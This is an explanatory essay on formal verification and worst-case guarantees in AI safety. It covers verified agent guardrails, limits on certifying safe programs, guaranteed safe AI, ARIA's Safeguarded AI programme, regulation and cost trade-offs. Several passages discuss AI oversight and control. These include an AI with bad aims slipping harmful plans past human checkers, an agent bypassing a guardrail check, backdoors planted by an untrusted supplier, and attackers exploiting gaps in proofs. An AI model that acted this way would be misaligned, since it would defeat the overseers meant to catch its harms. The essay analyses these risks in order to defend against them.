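Other researchers apply the idea to learned skills and to agents. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a system that studied a small trained network, wrote a Python program to do the same job, and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. The speaker calls this a toy example, and the proof covers the program rather than the network. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make an agent translate each planned action into logic, which a solver checks against fixed rules before the action runs. No attack succeeded in their two test scenarios, but the guarantee assumes that the translation is faithful and that the agent can't bypass the check.

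### Why a sound rulebook rejects some safe programs

Suppose a gatekeeper decides which AI-written programs may run, using a rulebook that certifies a program only on evidence that a computer can check in finite time. The rulebook is sound if it never certifies an unsafe program. Pérez-Acle (2026) proved in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that if programs can run for an unlimited time, a sound rulebook always fails to certify some safe programs.

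Suppose a program is safe if it never performs some forbidden operation. For any sound rulebook R, one can write a program q that does the following:

1. Search through every possible piece of evidence for one that makes R certify q.
2. If the search succeeds, perform the forbidden operation.

(A standard technique allows a program to refer to its own code.) If R certified q, then q would find the evidence and perform the forbidden operation, so R would have certified an unsafe program. A sound R therefore never certifies q. As a result, q searches forever and never performs the forbidden operation, so it is a safe program that R does not certify. Adding a rule for q creates a new rulebook, for which someone can write a new q. In Pérez-Acle's demonstrations, q was less than 1,000 characters longer than the rulebook it was written against.

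The same difficulty can arise with more ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle's example program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, then still open, is true.

For this kind of rule, one can at least confirm every violation by running the program until it happens. Two other rules are harder: a program's public output must not depend on a secret, and every request must eventually get an answer. For these, no sound rulebook can certify every program that complies or identify every program that doesn't.

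A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until the limit. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program, because a program could run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted. A monitor can avoid prediction by blocking the forbidden operation whenever a program attempts it.

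Unlike the claims about prompts that get past every guardrail, this theorem doesn't imply that anything unsafe gets through. A gatekeeper can stay sound by rejecting whatever it can't certify. Linux does this with small programs that extend the core of the operating system, running only those its verifier can prove safe. Pérez-Acle describes the aim as a checkable list that includes every program the gatekeeper must admit and no unsafe ones. The list can include or omit other safe programs.

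The drawback is that the gatekeeper rejects some useful programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on every possible simple machine with three, four or five states. A rule that admits only machines without the forbidden operation is sound, but it accepted only 71.9% of the safe three-state machines and 47.3% of the safe five-state ones. For the rule about secrets, the simplest sound test accepted 35.3% and 10.9%, respectively. More careful methods did better on 483,641 very short programs, settling 98.2% of cases for the forbidden operation without a mistake, but only 42.6% of the cases with a known answer for secrets.

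Rejecting a program is a problem only if the program is useful, and nobody needs q. The results of Pirzada and colleagues give a better idea of how many useful programs a checker would reject. A gatekeeper that required their method to succeed would have rejected at least half of the certificate parsers. Programmers can sometimes reduce these rejections by rewriting a program in a form that is easier to verify.

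### Guaranteed safe AI

A contract describes what a program does, but people often care more about what happens as a result. Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", which extends the approach to consequences by combining three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system, or each of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model, or else bounds the probability that it doesn't.

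In one example, an AI system screens DNA sequences before anyone makes them. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the system accepts a sequence only if it can verify that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read). They put standardized tests at 2 and automated searches for failures at 4 or 5. Strong guarantees start at 8, where evaluators know how much of the range of possibilities they haven't yet covered.

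The guarantee can't be better than the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step (here ε is a probability, not a perturbation size). If a plan is provably safe in the model for n steps, it is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.1%, this bound is 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an ε of about 1 in 100,000, and the proof can't show that the model is this accurate. By the rule of three, a test to show this would need about 300,000 steps without an error, under the same conditions as in use.

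Predictive accuracy may not be enough for safe decisions either. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews research on AI systems that plan with learned world models and finds that errors in observation, memory or control can also lead to unsafe decisions.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest defining a range of possible human behaviour and requiring the system to be safe across all of it, without predicting what anyone will do. If the range is too wide, the system becomes useless. For example, a car that had to be safe whatever pedestrians did might never move. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system in use and switching to a simpler backup when events contradict the world model.

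### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to physical objects. It gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that its landing software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

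Biology is even harder. Dickson describes a 2022 simulation of a single, unusually simple cell that covered 20 minutes of its life. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating some 36 trillion cells for years. The speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* says such proposals ask for something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson adds that even a correct proof about a machine doesn't show that the user's machine matches the one in the proof. Confirming that would require continual physical inspection.

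One commenter on the post replied that the proposals are narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain known pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a human body. This is a good answer for those pathogens, but it doesn't cover new ones.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the general objection in two ways. First, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and using a world model at least makes them explicit. Second, an AI system that could reliably carry out a complicated, dangerous plan would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. The second argument is weaker, because a model that an AI system can use may not be one that people can check. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and understandable.

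Steve Omohundro, one of their co-authors, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. Another commenter agreed that this could work for proving that a program does what its owner wants, but argued that it is much harder to prove that the program will never harm anything else. A series of harmless-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, and a proof would have to rule this out for every system the program could reach. Omohundro answered that the main aim is to protect software, cryptography and hardware from attack by AI. Dickson also supports verifying critical code, so the two sides disagree mostly about how far proofs can extend beyond it.

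### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. The programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple, and its original plan was to use AI under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would build support for deploying powerful AI only through verified gatekeepers.

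The plan has since changed a great deal. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explains that the agency stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI for the programme because general models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for that team to software tools for modelling and proof. It later also cancelled the second round of projects on physical systems. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann, who took over as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and makes cybersecurity the new plan's first priority.

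Cybersecurity suits the method because the specifications mostly concern software, and there is already evidence that it works. In an earlier US military research programme, verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, teams can now apply to build security software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to make larger proofs practical. A separate team will attack each system, which could expose false assumptions in its proof. ARIA acknowledges that some routes of attack are outside the programme's scope and need other defences.

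The programme runs until the end of 2027, and ARIA is still building and testing its main set of tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page highlights one project, on medicine supply chains. The project's team has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of how the chains work, and begun developing products with companies.

AI will probably speed up the search for proofs more than the work of deciding what to prove. Ammann writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". The programme is therefore also funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and cases that a specification overlooks.

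## When is a worst-case guarantee worth its cost?

A worst-case guarantee can reduce accuracy, increase computing time and require effort to write a specification. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that powerful systems need one anyway, because a bad failure could quickly cause irreversible damage. Good average performance on the training distribution doesn't rule out such a failure, since the system may meet new kinds of input in use, or fail on an input so rare that it never came up in training.

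Christiano's goal is a model that never produces an output that an overseer smarter than the model would call catastrophic. This is narrower than perfect performance because it targets malign failures, in which the model uses its abilities to do something actively harmful, rather than benign ones, in which it is merely incompetent.

- **Adversarial training.** Developers train the model on catastrophic inputs that a search finds, but the search will miss some. Christiano imagines that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching would then find 23 failures, and a thousand years of equivalent experience in use would turn up ten more.
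- **Verification.** A proof would rule out catastrophic inputs, but nobody can write down exactly what counts as catastrophic. Developers could train a slow, reliable model of the overseer and use it as the specification for a faster model. They would still have to trust the slow one.
- **Transparency.** Researchers would look for danger in the model's internal workings. Training makes part of a model capable only if that part is active during training. A malign failure takes capability, so the parts behind it should already be doing something on the training data, where researchers can study them.

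If developers use transparency to find failures and train away every one they see, the failures that remain may be the ones they can't see. Christiano would therefore treat even one failure found this way as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

One commenter doubted that these methods would produce a guarantee, partly because nobody could prove that transparency reveals every failure. The objection has held up well, since Go programs still lost to new attackers after repeated retraining, and proofs about language models remain narrow. But the methods' weaknesses don't make an irreversible failure any less serious. Christiano doubted that machine learning could produce aligned systems at all if nobody solved the problem.

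### Different reasons to assume the worst

Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, points out that people assume the worst for several different reasons, which they often confuse. One reason is that something is optimizing against them. If an AI system with bad aims proposes plans and ten smart people check them, the system will probably find a harmful plan that the checkers miss, even though only a small share of possible plans are harmful.

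A worst-case guarantee is appropriate when an adversary is searching for the worst option. If most of the options just happen to be bad, it is more useful to estimate how many are bad. For example, training might tend to produce untrustworthy models because most of the models it could produce are untrustworthy, but it isn't searching for the worst one. If half of the possible models were trustworthy, the chance of getting a trustworthy one would be about 50%.

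Shlegeris's other reasons don't require an adversary either. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message because a method that is secure under that assumption also works in easier conditions. Unlikely problems can also add up. If 100 independent problems each have a 1% chance of occurring, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. People also tend to make plans that are too optimistic.

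The last reason concerns where safety work does the most good. Suppose the chance of success, p, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as the amount of work grows. A little extra work then raises p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. Someone who expects success should therefore prepare for conditions worse than they expect, while someone who expects failure should work on the more hopeful scenarios. This argument doesn't always favour pessimism.

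### When the worst case recommends the slower algorithm

In computer science, worst-case analysis has sometimes been misleading. Roughgarden's *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* (2019) calls the simplex method perhaps the most famous example. This method from the 1940s solves linear programs, which are problems of finding the highest value of a linear expression within linear limits. The permitted points form a shape with flat sides, and a best solution lies at one of its corners. The method starts at a corner and moves along edges to better corners until no neighbouring corner is better.

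In 1972, Klee and Minty showed that some contrived linear programs make this extremely slow. A small program of this kind is:

maximize z, with 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, 0.1x ≤ y ≤ 1 − 0.1x, and 0.1y ≤ z ≤ 1 − 0.1y.

The permitted points form a slightly squashed cube. Suppose the method tries moving x to its other limit, then y, then z, and takes the first move that raises z. Its route is:

| Move | x | y | z |
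|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The method visits all eight corners, although the best one is a single move from the start. With n variables, the same pattern takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At a billion moves a second, a problem with 50 variables would take 13 days and one with 100 would take 40 trillion years.

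The simplex method routinely solves linear programs with millions of variables. The ellipsoid method, the first linear programming algorithm with a good worst-case running time, is much slower in practice. Anyone who chose between the two by their worst cases would have picked the slower one. The search for a better worst case was still useful, because interior-point methods, which arrived five years later, have a good worst case and are also fast in practice.

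Spielman and Teng explained why the simplex method almost never meets its worst cases in practice. They took an arbitrary linear program and added random noise with standard deviation σ to its numbers. For one version of the simplex method, the expected running time is then at most polynomial in the program's size and 1/σ. Real data usually contain small errors, so this is a reasonable model of ordinary use, but the result offers no protection against someone who can choose the exact numbers.

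Another remedy is to keep the worst case but take it over a more realistic set of inputs. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds some of a program's data in blocks called pages. For any fixed rule about which page to discard, some sequence of requests misses the cache every time, so the worst case over all sequences can't separate good rules from bad ones. But real programs tend to request the same pages again. If every run of w requests involves at most about √w different pages, a cache of 10,000 pages that discards the least recently used one will miss at most 1% of requests, even in the worst case.

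### Bad classifiers that training almost never finds

Learning theorists have traditionally taken the worst case over models instead of inputs, by bounding the error of the worst model that fits the training data. Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020), in *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, compared that model with typical ones, using linear classifiers that tell handwritten zeros from ones. With 350 training images of 784 pixels each, infinitely many of these classifiers fit the data perfectly. They drew 10,000 of these at random, and nearly all were at least 95% accurate on new images. For classifiers that tell shirts from trousers, about 60% reached 95%, and nearly all reached 92%.

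Researchers have deliberately built classifiers that fit every training image and got almost every new image wrong, but random draws practically never produce one. In *Beyond Worst-Case Generalization in Modern Machine Learning*, Theisen expects essentially never to encounter such classifiers in practice.

Tolerating a few bad classifiers also takes much less data than ruling them all out, as *Rethinking generalization of classifiers in separable classes scenarios and over-parameterized regimes* (2024) shows. Suppose there are 10³⁰⁰ possible classifiers, one in every million is perfect, and "bad" means an error rate above 5%. The probability that a bad classifier fits n random examples, meaning it classifies them all correctly, is at most 0.95ⁿ. The standard calculation requires about 13,600 examples for 99% confidence that no bad classifier fits them all. About 360 are enough for bad classifiers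 to make up less than 1%, on average, of those that fit.

Even when very bad classifiers are rare, the typical one may not be good. Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, studied linear classifiers under two mathematical models of the data, with few examples relative to the number of dimensions. They proved that nearly all classifiers that fit the data have about the same accuracy. But over a wide range of conditions, gradient descent, the usual training method, finds a better classifier than the vast majority of these. They conclude that good classifiers are abundant only when the two classes are very far apart. Otherwise, good results depend on the training method finding an unusually good one.

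Typical-case analysis suits this question because ordinary training isn't designed to find a bad model. A supplier who plants a backdoor produces one deliberately, so these results aren't reassuring about models from an untrusted source. The experiments also measured each classifier's average error over inputs, which doesn't show how it handles adversarial examples. The results cover linear classifiers and simple networks with only one trained layer, not language models.

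### The best worst case, or one that is good enough?

Readers of Shlegeris's argument disagreed about whether worst-case problems are easier or harder than average-case ones. One thought that assuming the worst often makes a problem radically easier to think about. Another replied that in machine learning it usually makes the problem impossible, because of the "no free lunch" theorem. Under this theorem, no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. A third thought the theorem made worst-case problems trivial instead.

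Both replies can be right because they concern different goals. Suppose new images could have any labels. Whatever a classifier predicts, some labelling makes every prediction wrong, so every classifier has a worst-case accuracy of 0%. Finding a classifier with the best possible worst-case accuracy is then trivial, because they all tie, but finding one with a worst-case accuracy of 90% is impossible.

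The discussion arrived at this distinction: optimizing for the worst case is usually easier than optimizing for the average, while finding an option that is good enough in the worst case is harder. The second half follows from a simple inequality. If f(θ, x) is the score of option θ on input x, then

min f(θ, x) ≤ E[f(θ, x)].

An option whose lowest score is acceptable therefore has an acceptable average too, but a good average says little about the lowest score.

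The worst case is easier to analyze than the average when the worst input is obvious. An engineer designing a shelf can plan for the heaviest permitted load and ignore lighter ones. For a neural network, finding the worst input is NP-hard in general, while estimating the average takes only a random sample. Safety also requires the worst case to be acceptable, and even the best achievable worst case may be a catastrophe.

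One reader proposed minimizing regret, the gap between an option's result and the best result available. Low worst-case regret is a more realistic aim than good worst-case predictions, but it means only that no available option was much better.

### What regulators ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It sets no numerical minimum and doesn't require a proof. Technical standards are supposed to supply the details, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

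Partly because of this delay, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Since 2 December 2026, the same regulation has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, but even this ban doesn't require a worst-case guarantee. For systems not intended for that purpose, it applies when such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards are inadequate. Safeguards can be adequate if they match the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the likelihood of such images. An unforeseeable jailbreak that can't be reproduced wouldn't put a developer in breach.

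Aviation has more experience with proofs. Since 2011, a supplement called DO-333 has set out how developers of conventional aircraft software can use mathematical proofs in place of some tests. Trained networks are harder to fit into such a scheme because their behaviour comes from data rather than written requirements.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for AI in aviation. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, sets out specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not responded by September. A second proposal will apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

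EASA classifies AI by how much control people keep. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems act under human oversight, and level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. A guarantee about the system itself is more valuable at level 3 because there may be nobody to catch a mistake, whereas a pilot can reject a bad suggestion from a level 1 system. EASA extended its draft guidance to level 3 in June 2026.

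### The cost at which the choice flips

Suppose a company is choosing between two models to handle a million requests. A correct answer is worth $1 and an ordinary mistake costs nothing. Model A answers 97% of requests correctly, but on each request it has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, such as deleting a customer's records. Model B answers 92% correctly, since making a model easy to certify often lowers its accuracy, but it has been proved never to cause this disaster on any permitted input.

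If a disaster costs C dollars, the expected value per request is 0.97 − C/1,000,000 for model A and 0.92 for model B. The two are equal when C is $50,000.

| Cost of one disaster | Expected value of model A | Expected value of model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $969,000 | $920,000 |
| $10,000 | $960,000 | $920,000 |
| $50,000 | $920,000 | $920,000 |
| $100,000 | $870,000 | $920,000 |
| $1,000,000 | −$30,000 | $920,000 |

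Someone who compared only accuracy would choose model A in every row. Comparing only the worst outcomes would instead lead them to choose model B even if a disaster cost one cent, giving up about $50,000 to avoid an expected loss of one cent.

In general, the choice flips at

C = (difference in accuracy) / (difference in disaster probability).

The company can measure the accuracies easily, but it is unlikely to know the probability of a disaster. If that probability were one in a billion for model A, model A would be the better choice as long as a disaster cost less than $50 million, instead of $50,000. After 10,000 tests without a disaster, the rule of three puts the probability below 0.03%. That bound is low enough to justify choosing model A only if a disaster costs less than about $167. Raising that limit to $50,000 would take 3 million tests without a disaster.

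An attacker can change which model is the better choice, even if the models stay the same. If one request in 10,000 comes from someone who can trigger the disaster in model A every time, model B becomes the better choice once a disaster costs more than about $500. However, the proof protects model B only if the attacker's inputs are in the set the proof covers.

Gaps in the proof matter less when no attacker is looking for them. If the proof's assumptions fail on a random 10% of requests, and model B is as risky as model A on those requests, the choice between the models changes at about $56,000 instead of $50,000. An attacker who could find the gaps would remove most of the proof's benefit, and the same limit applies to guaranteed safe AI.

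Expected value can be the wrong measure for a disaster the company couldn't survive, which is the kind of failure that concerns Christiano. Model A's risk of one in a million per request gives it a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster over the million requests. Keeping that chance below 1% requires a risk of at most about one in 100 million per request, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million tests without a disaster. A proof makes those tests unnecessary, but someone still has to check that its specification describes the disaster correctly.
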